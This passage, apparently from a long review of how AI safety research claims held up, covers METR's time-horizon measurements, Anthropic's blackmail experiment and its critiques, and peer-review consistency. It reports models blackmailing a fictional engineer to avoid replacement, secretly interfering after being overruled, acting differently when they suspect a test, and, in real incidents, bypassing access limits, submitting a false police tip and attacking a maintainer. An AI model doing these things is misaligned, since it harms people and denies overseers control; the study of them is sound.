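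Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the chart also helped build support for slowing AI development, including from Senator Bernie Sanders and from Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report. This is their judgement, and they did not measure the chart's influence. They also report that *The New York Times* compared the chart to Moore's law, the long-running doubling in the number of transistors on a chip. The 2026 edition of Bengio's report was more cautious than most headlines. Its summary described AI agents as reliably completing some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, which is close to the 80% horizons of the time.

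In a progress report from late 2025, METR (2025) planned for its research on AI capabilities to "feed directly into company risk management and government risk tracking". But by November 2026, the time horizon was no longer the main evidence in at least one assessment of a company's model. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 for Anthropic's system card, METR (2026) based its conclusion about tasks with checkable answers mainly on one demanding engineering task and on information from Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit the text, but METR approved the final version.

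### Tidy tasks and real work

A computer program scores nearly every task in METR's set, so the goal has to be clear and the answer easy to check. Much real work is vaguer and involves other people. Kwa and colleagues tried to measure this difference by rating the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the situation was new or a resource was limited. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8. The researchers thought writing a good research paper would score at least 9.

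For tasks of the same length, each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by roughly eight percentage points, but models improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones. This similar rate of improvement is METR's best defence of the trend, although the evidence covers only the lower half of the messiness scale.

METR has since reported two more limits of this measure. Agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole than when it used only automatic tests. Horizons in other fields also grew exponentially but started from very different levels, and METR expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. So an eight-hour horizon on software tasks doesn't mean AI can complete eight-hour tasks in law or accounting.

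A November 2026 test at Epoch AI suggests that AI models still do worse on real work than on tidy tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. One employer's standard is a narrow test, but it includes the kind of judgement that automatic scoring leaves out.

### The human timings

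METR calculates a task's length only from the times of people who finished it. This is a problem for the longer tasks, because only 286 of the 558 recorded attempts succeeded. If the people who failed would have needed more time than those who finished, the tasks take people longer than their official lengths, and the models' true horizons are also longer.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's public data to test how much this matters. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

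If METR gave its harder tasks to its better programmers, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short. This would change the slope and make the newest models look worse than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this error without more data from METR.

How long a task takes also depends on how well the person knows the project. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real problems from METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the staff's times would predict. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. The comparison used only five problems, so the range of 5 to 18 is rough.

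### Long tasks and the shape of the curve

As models improved, METR's estimates came to depend on its longest tasks, of which it had few. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique prompted by the high score of Claude Opus 4.5, argues that a company could raise its model's horizon considerably by getting a few long tasks right, through luck or by training on similar ones. METR keeps most of the tasks private and has people check suspicious runs for cheating, which offers some protection but doesn't address the small number of long tasks.

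In January 2026, METR published a revised set of 228 tasks, which increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). This made its time horizon estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the 95% interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had human timings for only five of the 31 long tasks, one fewer than in the earlier set, and estimated the rest. The intervals don't account for errors in those estimated timings, so they are too narrow.

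Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, questioned METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. When they fitted a curve without this assumption, difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Equal steps on METR's chart may therefore not represent equal gains in ability. On their curve, a model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 improves much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. Their curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did. They do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

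In March 2026, METR (2026) also described its own mistake in regularisation, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following the data too closely. Correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR added that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices like how to regularise the curve as models completed more of the tasks.

Outsiders could do these checks because METR, unlike the Illinois team that tested GPT-4's hacking, had published its analysis code and the result of every run.

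### How far the line can go

Kwa and colleagues extended the trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. They expected AI to reach it between late 2028 and early 2031, if the trend continued and applied to real tasks. Their calculation is much more sensitive to the growth rate than to the starting level. Going from o1's 39 minutes to one month takes about eight doublings, at about seven months each. If o1's true horizon were half as long, AI would need one more doubling and reach one month about seven months later. If each doubling took twice as long, AI would reach it almost five years later.

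This is why critics' corrections to the level have had little effect on forecasts, and why the choice of period matters so much:

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figure of 196 days differs from the preprint's 212 because it includes models released later in 2025. Horizons grow about 3.6-fold a year if they double every 196 days, and about sevenfold if they double every 131 days. METR attributes the faster recent trend partly to the new tasks, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Changing the tasks can therefore change the estimated growth rate as well as the estimated horizons.

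*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated time horizons with those OpenAI and Google report for work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This gap is a serious warning for anyone who uses the chart to predict when AI will replace researchers, but it doesn't show that METR's measurements are wrong. The extrapolations convert scores from a different index into METR's units, so they are not METR's own estimates. The companies' tasks are also messier. If the companies timed tasks by staff who knew the projects well, the 5-fold to 18-fold difference METR found between contractors and maintainers could explain much of the gap.

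### The estimates in 2026

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first four rows come from the January revision, which predates the March correction, so the figures for the newer models should be somewhat lower. The last row is the estimate Cotra gave in March. Its upper limit is more than twelve times its lower limit, and one could hardly tell from the data whether the model handles most of a day's work or more than a week's.

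In April the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) warned in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart "might be obsolete soon". METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May and said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Nguyen and Fithian treat that model as the last point on the original chart.

On November 20, METR released a successor, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially. But models designed no new AI evaluations that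 METR's staff considered useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The summary wrongly attributes a four-month doubling time to the original chart, which showed seven months.

Some forecasters now rely on other evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) shortened their forecasts in November after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate comes from a separate study of work inside the company, so it doesn't confirm the time-horizon trend.

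### The developer trial

METR's July 2025 trial tested whether AI saves programmers time. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was available.

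Random assignment makes the trial good evidence about the developers, projects and tools it studied. The trial also shows that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them, which is a reason to distrust surveys of time saved. Headlines soon turned the result into a general claim that AI makes programmers slower. METR had warned against this generalization when it published the trial, noting that the result might not apply to most developers, less familiar code or later models.

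The trial's result can be consistent with the March preprint, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed half of all one-hour tasks, because those tasks were an hour's work for someone new to the project. If maintainers are 5 to 18 times as fast, the same task would take them about 3 to 12 minutes, and a developer could easily spend that long writing instructions for the model and checking its code. The two studies also scored work differently, since an automatic test accepts any code that runs correctly, while a maintainer may reject it for poor style or missing documentation.

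METR ran a follow-up with newer tools but had trouble interpreting the results. Some developers did not want to submit tasks they might have to do without AI, which probably removed many of the tasks on which AI helped most. Many developers had also begun running several AI agents at once, as METR (2026) reported in February. If a developer supervises three agents for an hour and finishes three tasks, it is unclear whether each task took an hour or 20 minutes. METR thought developers were probably gaining more from AI than they had in early 2025, but considered the new data weak evidence of how much and decided to change the study's design.

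The 19% result was therefore out of date within about seven months, though nobody had found a mistake in it. It is still a sound estimate for early-2025 tools, but a poor guide to what a company should expect from current ones. The preprint's findings dated in the same way. METR's revised estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is still about an hour, but the best models passed that within months. Progress was also faster than the seven-month doubling time the preprint reported, which would have taken the best horizon from one hour to a little over three hours in a year. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, about a year later, was 12 hours.

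Slow studies have particular difficulty keeping up with new models, and several came out while Active Site's biology trial was still running. METR's latest approach is to compare AI models with each other. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and eight hours of working time to make a program for fine-tuning models run faster. Those with Fable 5 achieved in about 4.4 hours what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covers one task and can't show how either group would have done without AI, but METR didn't have to recruit programmers willing to work without it.

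## Anthropic's blackmail experiment and the dispute over what it shows

Anthropic's best-known safety experiment was set in fictional companies, whereas METR's trial tested real programmers on real work. Anthropic first described the experiment in May 2025, in the system card for its Claude 4 models, and gave more detail that June in the report *Agentic Misalignment*, which later appeared on arXiv. The researchers had 16 models from across the industry act as AI agents in these companies, and some of the models threatened to expose an employee's affair to avoid being replaced. The main dispute is over what this shows about how models behave outside the test.

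### The fictional office

The programmer Simon Willison quotes the system card's description of the set-up in *Agentic Misalignment*, a blog post named after the report. Claude Opus 4 had access to emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recall in their follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, that other scenarios involved corporate espionage and murder.

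The best-known figure is 96%. Anthropic's May 2026 post *Teaching Claude why* says that earlier models blackmailed "up to 96% of the time" and names Opus 4 as the model with that rate. The figure is therefore a maximum for one model, in test runs where the researchers had already supplied a threat to the model, a secret it could use for blackmail and an email account. The same post gives lower starting rates for two training experiments. One started from a blackmail rate of 65%, and the other from an average of 22% across blackmail and two other kinds of misconduct.

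The scenario also ruled out other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure. The researchers acknowledge this in the report's supplementary materials, as *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out. Nobody told the model to blackmail anyone, but blackmail was one of the few options it had left.

### From a system card to policymakers

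The press covered the story before the June report appeared. Willison called the blackmail passage one of the system card's most entertaining details and was not surprised that it had drawn so much media attention. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) left the simulation out of its headline but mentioned it in the second sentence.

Headlines left out more detail a year later, when Anthropic explained what it had done about the behaviour. In *Anthropic finds answer*, heise online promised to explain "Why Claude blackmailed software developers", though the engineer in the test was fictional. Gulf News also omitted the fictional setting from its headline, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Anthropic had made this easy by putting the word "fictional" in parentheses in its post and then writing in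 the next sentence that the models "blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down".

The explanation also became simpler. In its post, Anthropic considered two causes: its later training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, or the behaviour came from the model's initial training on large amounts of text and later training had failed to remove it. It favoured the second, partly because a scaled-down version of its safety training barely reduced the rate in a smaller model. On X, the company went further and blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and both outlets quoted that version. The scaled-down experiment suggests that safety training did too little, but it doesn't show which texts were responsible.

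Press accounts of the same post also disagreed about whether the problem had been solved. heise online described it as "considered solved", while The Jerusalem Post reported that Anthropic still treated it as an active safety problem. The Jerusalem Post's account is closer to the post, in which Anthropic concedes that its audits can't yet rule out that Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own. Digital Watch's *Safety experiments spark debate over Anthropic’s Claude AI model*, which covered remarks by Anthropic's policy chief, Daisy McGregor, stressed that the results came from controlled experiments rather than normal public use.

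Anthropic turned the experiment into a routine test. The result first drew attention in one system card, and the contents list of a later one, the *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, includes an "Agentic misalignment suite".

The experiment also reached governments through advocates. The head of a think tank that briefs European and international officials wrote in 2026 that the paper had been "essential" and that the group had used it in most of its presentations to policymakers. This is unusually direct evidence of uptake, but it comes from the presenters and doesn't show what officials concluded or did. The same writer complained that some people in charge of AI in government don't know what a jailbreak is. Such officials would depend on the presenter to tell them that the office was fictional and that the researchers had removed most of the alternatives.

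### What a contrived test can establish

The best case for the blackmail experiment is that researchers who want to study such behaviour early have to build a situation that invites it. Companies are giving AI agents access to email, code and money, and blackmail by an agent could do serious harm even if it were very rare. Car makers similarly drive cars into barriers at a chosen speed and angle to learn how well they protect passengers, rather than wait for accidents, although the test doesn't measure how often drivers hit barriers. A single threat is also enough to refute the belief that safety training has made such behaviour impossible. Lynch and colleagues add that a concrete failure gives developers something to measure and build safeguards against.

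When Anthropic looked for the cause of the blackmail, it concluded that the vast majority of its alignment training for Claude 4 had used ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools. That training had been good enough for chatbots but not for agents. Anthropic might have found the gap much later if it had dismissed the experiment's office scenario as too artificial to matter.

The crash-test comparison is weakest on frequency. Road-safety researchers have records of real accidents, which tell them how much a better test score is worth. Nobody has comparable records for AI agents. The number of blackmail threats to expect in ordinary use is:

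Expected threats = N × s × r

Here N is the number of agent sessions people start, s is the share of those sessions that resemble the office, and r is the rate of blackmail in sessions that do. Suppose N is a billion and r is 0.96. The formula gives about ten threats if one session in 100 million resembles the office, and 960 if one in a million does. The experiment estimates r only for the versions of the office that the researchers wrote, and it provides no information about s.

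*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which METR reviewed, judged the risk from the company's deployed models, including Opus 4, to be "very low, but not fully negligible". That is compatible with the 96% figure because the report's introduction limits its subject to autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophes (Anthropic, 2025), and a threat to reveal an affair would rarely do that. Still, a policymaker who had heard only the 96% figure would have a very different impression of the company's assessment.

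Another difference is that a car behaves the same whether or not the crash is a test, while an AI model may respond differently to a scenario that looks like a test. This could make a result misleading in either direction. The model might behave well because it recognises a test, or badly because the story seems to call for a villain.

### "Lessons from a Chimp"

Summerfield and eleven colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, posted the most developed criticism as a preprint in July 2025, after the June report. They compared research on "scheming", which they defined as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

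The ape research began with impressive stories. A chimpanzee called Washoe, on seeing a swan, made the signs for "water" and "bird". Researchers noted such successes without working out how often they would occur by chance. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped for similar success, documented every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs. Funders withdrew after he published his findings.

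Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in research on scheming: anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theories and language that attributes beliefs and desires to models. As far as they could tell, none of the main studies they reviewed as evidence of scheming had passed formal peer review. They don't claim that every criticism applies to every paper. The criticism about anecdotes fits the blackmail report poorly. They compare a single bad action to a tennis player's wrong call that a serve was out, which could be cheating or a mistake, but a model that makes a threat in nearly every run of a test is not making an isolated mistake.

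Summerfield and colleagues make a stronger criticism of the scenario itself. Terrace's trainers gave cues without meaning to, and the designers of the fictional office may have done something similar by supplying a goal, an obstacle, a secret and little else. On this reading, the model continued the story in the most obvious way. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster does not reveal what the actor wants or how the actor will behave offstage. They therefore object to the June report's description of models as "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions in pursuit of their goals", because the experiment measured only what the models wrote and did.

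Researchers can answer part of this with control conditions. If they run the same scenario without a plan to replace the model, they can learn whether that threat triggers the blackmail. If they add an honest way to object, they can learn whether the model uses it. Such comparisons explain what causes the behaviour in the simulated office, but even perfect controls would not show how often real offices resemble the simulated one.

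The actor comparison is less reassuring when the model can send real emails, because a threat does the same harm to the employee who receives it whether the model "wanted" to send it or was completing a familiar plot. In response to a related objection, Summerfield and colleagues argue that a model that is merely capable of harm is less dangerous than one with a tendency towards it, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. That is true of a model that schemes only on request, but nobody asked for blackmail in Anthropic's experiment.

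Their paper contains no experiment, so it can show that the evidence for scheming is weak but not that models don't scheme. The paper itself says that the danger deserves serious attention. It is also an unreviewed preprint with at least one careless contradiction. In describing a study of whether models admit to using a hint, it first states that they mentioned the hint in only 20% to 30% of cases, and later that they failed to mention it in 20% to 30% of cases.

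Summerfield and colleagues also give examples of good practice. They praise the emergent misalignment preprint, for instance, for testing when the behaviour generalises. They recommend that researchers vary the instructions, the model's training and the conflict between goals, and measure how often the harmful behaviour occurs under each condition. Researchers could still use contrived scenarios like the fictional office, but the tests would be more informative.

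### Results on newer models

By Anthropic's account, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the test, meaning that it never blackmails. The company's training experiments show why a perfect score needs careful interpretation:

| Extra training | What Anthropic measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour in scenarios much like the test | Average of three misconduct tests | 22% | 15% |
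| The same scenarios, with ethical reasoning added to the answers | Average of three misconduct tests | 22% | 3% |
| Documents about Claude's principles, and stories about admirable AIs | Blackmail | 65% | 19% |

A developer can lower a model's blackmail rate by training it on scenarios that closely resemble the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate near zero after such training, but Anthropic found that it still misbehaved in very different situations much more often than later models did. The company had more success with examples in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. These matched the best result from the first two kinds of training with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment. These results are better evidence of a real change in behaviour than Sonnet 4.5's near-zero blackmail rate, although Anthropic was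 again testing its own models.

The follow-up by Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures instead of repeating the old scenario. It isn't an independent replication either, since Lynch also led the original work and two of the five authors are at Anthropic, though one is at the AI Security Institute. In one simulation, a model working for an AI laboratory had objected to an experiment and been overruled. The team ran this 20 times on each of 12 models:

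| Model | Secretly interfered | Interfered but told the team |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Ten other models | 0 of 200 | 2 to 13 of 20 each |

Open interference was therefore common, but almost all secret interference came from one model. The method may partly explain this difference. The researchers developed the scenario by trying versions on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and they warn that other models might fail if the scenario were tailored to them. They also caution that 20 runs are too few to rank models. For a model that never interfered secretly in 20 runs, the 95% interval for the true rate extends to 16%. They name Grok 4.3 as the model that interfered least, with 3 runs out of 20, although they report 2 out of 20 for Claude Opus 4.7.

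Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more often than any other model. It interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference far too small to be meaningful with so few runs. A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has. The results don't show whether Gemini would do the same in a real laboratory.

Lynch and colleagues answer some of the criticisms raised in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They publish all the transcripts, give counts beside the striking examples, and call the results "early warning signs" rather than real incidents. But they still describe a model as pursuing "its own motivation", the kind of language Summerfield's team wanted researchers to justify.

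### Actions on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed behaviour that did affect the outside world. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and briefed the White House. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that the events had led the White House to direct AI firms to secure their systems. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

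The most widely reported case took place in July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The assignment seems largely to blame, because a model making up tasks on a page with a tip form is quite likely to fill in the form.

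In the fictional office, the model threatened a person to avoid being replaced, whereas in the October cases, on real websites, it mostly went around obstacles to its assigned task. Anthropic calls this "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. This definition covers the model's behavior and not its motives, which is close to what Summerfield and colleagues recommended. The October cases support the broad claim that AI agents sometimes take harmful steps nobody asked for, but they are not evidence that agents threaten people to protect themselves.

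Haiku 4.5, the model that sent the false tip, was also the first in Anthropic's run of perfect scores on the blackmail test. The test was never meant to detect careless use of web forms, so the false tip doesn't mean it failed, but it does show that a perfect score is not a general sign of good behaviour.

More serious incidents that year followed the same pattern. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during hacking exercises that were mistakenly connected to the internet. In July, Anthropic said the three cases it then knew of happened because the models believed they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation and acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on the models' statements about their beliefs. Summerfield and colleagues had warned against taking a model's written reasoning literally, mainly because doing so could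 make a model look like a schemer, but in these cases it had made the models look more innocent than they were.

Anthropic reached its new view partly by restarting the models from points in the original record and changing the evidence in front of them, which works like a control condition. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour when given stronger hints that the systems were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to recklessness and a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue, but it found no goals beyond the assigned task. The AI Security Institute saw similar behaviour in its own hacking tests. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers had allowed and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting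 incident* (2026).

A smaller incident more closely resembles the experiment's fictional office scenario. Lynch and colleagues describe an AI agent that submitted a change to matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. The agent had no secret to reveal and was not facing replacement, and one incident can't show how often agents behave this way. But it targeted a real person in a situation that no researcher had scripted.

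## What separated the findings that held up from those that did not

In Anthropic's simulated office, models did threaten an employee, but the experiment can't show how often an agent would do so in a real office. In most of the other cases, too, later work supported only part of the finding. The table compares all seven cases and judges each result against the authors' original claim. The two withdrawn papers count as one case but have separate rows because they failed for different reasons.

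| Claim as first made | Comparison | Materials released | Authors' stake | First uptake | First independent test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss falls smoothly with training compute, and most extra compute should go into larger models (2020) | Models of many sizes | Equations and charts | OpenAI was building large models | Months (GPT-3) | About 2 years | Curve held up; advice on model size did not |
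| Chatbots will make pandemic viruses "widely accessible" to untrained people (2023) | None | Scoring checklist withheld in the second exercise | Biosecurity researchers | Under 4 months (policy paper) | 7 months on paper, 32 in a laboratory | No clear uplift in the laboratory; a moderate effect remains possible |
| GPT-4 agents can autonomously exploit known flaws (2024) | Other models, and GPT-4 without the description, but no run without the web | No code, prompts or logs | University research programme | 6 days (press) | 10 days, on one flaw; no full repeat | Unresolved for GPT-4; true of 2026 models |
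| An AI tool raised materials discoveries by 44% (2024) | Random assignment, as reported | None; firm unnamed | A doctoral student's career | Weeks (press) | None; outside doubts after 2 months | Withdrawn |
| AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks (2025) | None | Table of attack counts | Two of four authors at a firm selling AI-based risk software | 5 months (trade press) | Over 6 months (check of the paper's own sources) | Taken down |
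| Training on insecure code makes models misaligned in general (2025) | Three comparison models | Training data | Safety researchers, with computing credits from OpenAI | Under 4 months (OpenAI) | Under 4 months | Held up in GPT-4o at a lower rate; unreliable in open models |
| The length of task AI can complete doubles every seven months (2025) | Human timings for the same tasks | Analysis code and run results; most tasks private | Nonprofit evaluator | Under 5 months (forecasts) | Reanalyses in 2026 | Exponential growth held up; the rate is out of date |
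| Models blackmail an employee to avoid replacement (2025) | Same scenarios across 16 models | Code | Developer of a tested model | Under a month (press) | Critique after 2 months, without a new experiment | Real in the scenario; frequency elsewhere unknown |

The best guide to whether a claim held up is how far it went beyond what its authors had measured. Kaplan's team measured loss and drew a conclusion about loss. Betley's team trained the same model on secure and insecure code and drew a conclusion about the difference. The MIT class produced groups' reports of what chatbots had told them, but its conclusion was about who could obtain a pandemic virus. The ransomware paper counted all attacks by certain groups, but its conclusion was about AI's part in them. A reader could have noticed these gaps on the day the papers were posted.

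The materials paper is the exception, because the doubt there was about whether the data were genuine.

Comparison conditions also mattered, but having some was not enough. The two claims with no comparison held up poorly. The hacking preprint had several comparisons but not the most important one, a run without web access, and its central question is still open more than two years later.

Releasing materials affected how soon a question could be settled more than what the answer was. The ransomware paper, for example, was discredited by a table it included. The best measurement of the effect of sharing comes from SCORE, a US-funded programme that tested published social science research on a large scale. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), SCORE's analysts approximately reproduced 91% of the papers that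 came with both data and code, but only 38% of those for which they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Part of that gap may be because careful researchers are more willing to share, and part because the analysts made mistakes when rebuilding the data.

The authors' stake in a finding is a poor guide to whether it held up. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the scaling laws, and the main curve still held up. How quickly a finding spread is no better a guide, since the hacking claim reached the press in six days and the ransomware claim took five months.

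### Why seven famous cases give no success rate

Two of the eight papers in the table were withdrawn, but this is not a sound basis for estimating how many AI safety preprints are unreliable. The withdrawn papers are in the table because they were withdrawn, and all eight are there because they were widely known. Even if the sample were random, two out of eight would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 65%.

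Famous findings are probably wrong more often than obscure ones, because reporters prefer surprising results, which are less likely to be true. As a made-up example, suppose researchers test 1,000 surprising ideas, of which 5% are true, and 1,000 ordinary ones, of which half are true. Their studies detect 80% of true effects and wrongly report an effect for 5% of false ideas. The surprising ideas produce 40 correct findings and about 48 false ones, so fewer than half of the positive results are right. For the ordinary ideas, 94% of the positive results are right, even though the researchers were equally careful.

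Famous findings also get more scrutiny. A critic like Kevin Beaumont may never examine a false claim in an obscure preprint, so nobody lists it as a failure. These two effects make famous cases a poor basis for estimating how reliable the rest are.

Estimating how often findings hold up requires sampling papers before anyone knows how they will turn out. The SCORE project drew its claims from 3,900 papers published in 62 journals from 2009 to 2018. Its teams tried to replicate findings from 164 of these papers and succeeded for 49% of them by the usual criterion, a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) also gives a slightly higher figure, 55% of 274 claims, because some papers contributed several claims. On average, effects in the replications were less than half as large as in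 the originals. No comparable project appears to exist for AI safety.

### Two committees, one paper

All 164 of those papers had appeared in journals, which is evidence against the idea that peer review would have separated the sound findings from the unsound ones in the seven cases. The cases themselves give mixed evidence. Reviewers accepted Hoffmann's paper with a fitting error in it, and a leading economics journal reportedly invited a revision of the materials paper. But almost any reviewer would have asked what "AI-enabled" meant in the ransomware paper, and most would have asked the biology teams for a control group. I can't predict with much confidence how review would have gone, because a decision depends heavily on which reviewers a paper gets.

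In 2021, NeurIPS measured how often its review committees disagreed about the same paper. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe the experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. The organisers picked a tenth of submissions at random and sent each to two committees, without telling either about the other. The committees disagreed on 203 (23.0%) of the 882 papers still under consideration when the reviews came out. If each committee had accepted papers at random at the actual average rate of 22.7%, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%.

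The 23.0% disagreement rate makes the process look more consistent than it was, because most submissions are rejected, and agreeing on those is easy. The rate also counts 118 papers withdrawn after review as agreements, and excluding them raises it to 26.6%. Among papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. The committees agreed least on the top papers. They chose 29 and 25 for special presentations, with only three in common, so being chosen for one adds little information about a paper beyond the acceptance itself.

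Only a minority of these disagreements were about errors. When the organisers later showed senior reviewers the other committee's verdict, the reviewers called the paper borderline in 48% of responses and said the other committee had been right in only 7%. But in some cases one committee had found a wrong proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. That kind of failure matters for safety evidence. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran a smaller version of the experiment in 2014, in which the committees disagreed on 25.9% of papers. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), they attributed about half of the variation in scores to reviewers' subjective opinions.

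Whether review has become less consistent since then depends on which scores one uses. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimated from public scores that two committees at ICLR would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, looked at scores from before the authors replied and found that they distinguished papers less well every year from 2023 to 2027. In their simulation, a second set of reviewers would accept only 47% of the papers on the 2027 list again, down from 56% in 2023. (Chance alone would give 32%.)

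The two results are compatible because Huang used scores from after the discussion, where Arbuzov's team also found no trend. Discussion makes reviewers of the same paper agree more, but it may not make them more accurate. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores rose only from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after.

### Errors in accepted papers

Two committees can agree on a paper and still miss the same mistake. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, in 2,500 papers accepted by NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal TMLR. It flagged an average of 4.66 per paper. Most were minor, but 24% of the ICLR papers, 31% of the NeurIPS papers and 36% of the TMLR papers had at least one that might affect how readers interpret or use the results.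 One paper overstated the size of a dataset a hundredfold.

The researchers checked 316 of the flags by hand and confirmed 263, or 83%. They also planted 90 errors in papers of their own, and the checker found 60% of them, so the true number of mistakes could well be higher than the count. The study did not compare the papers with their versions before review, or with rejected papers, so it shows that many errors get through review but not how many reviewers catch.

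### Preprints and their journal versions

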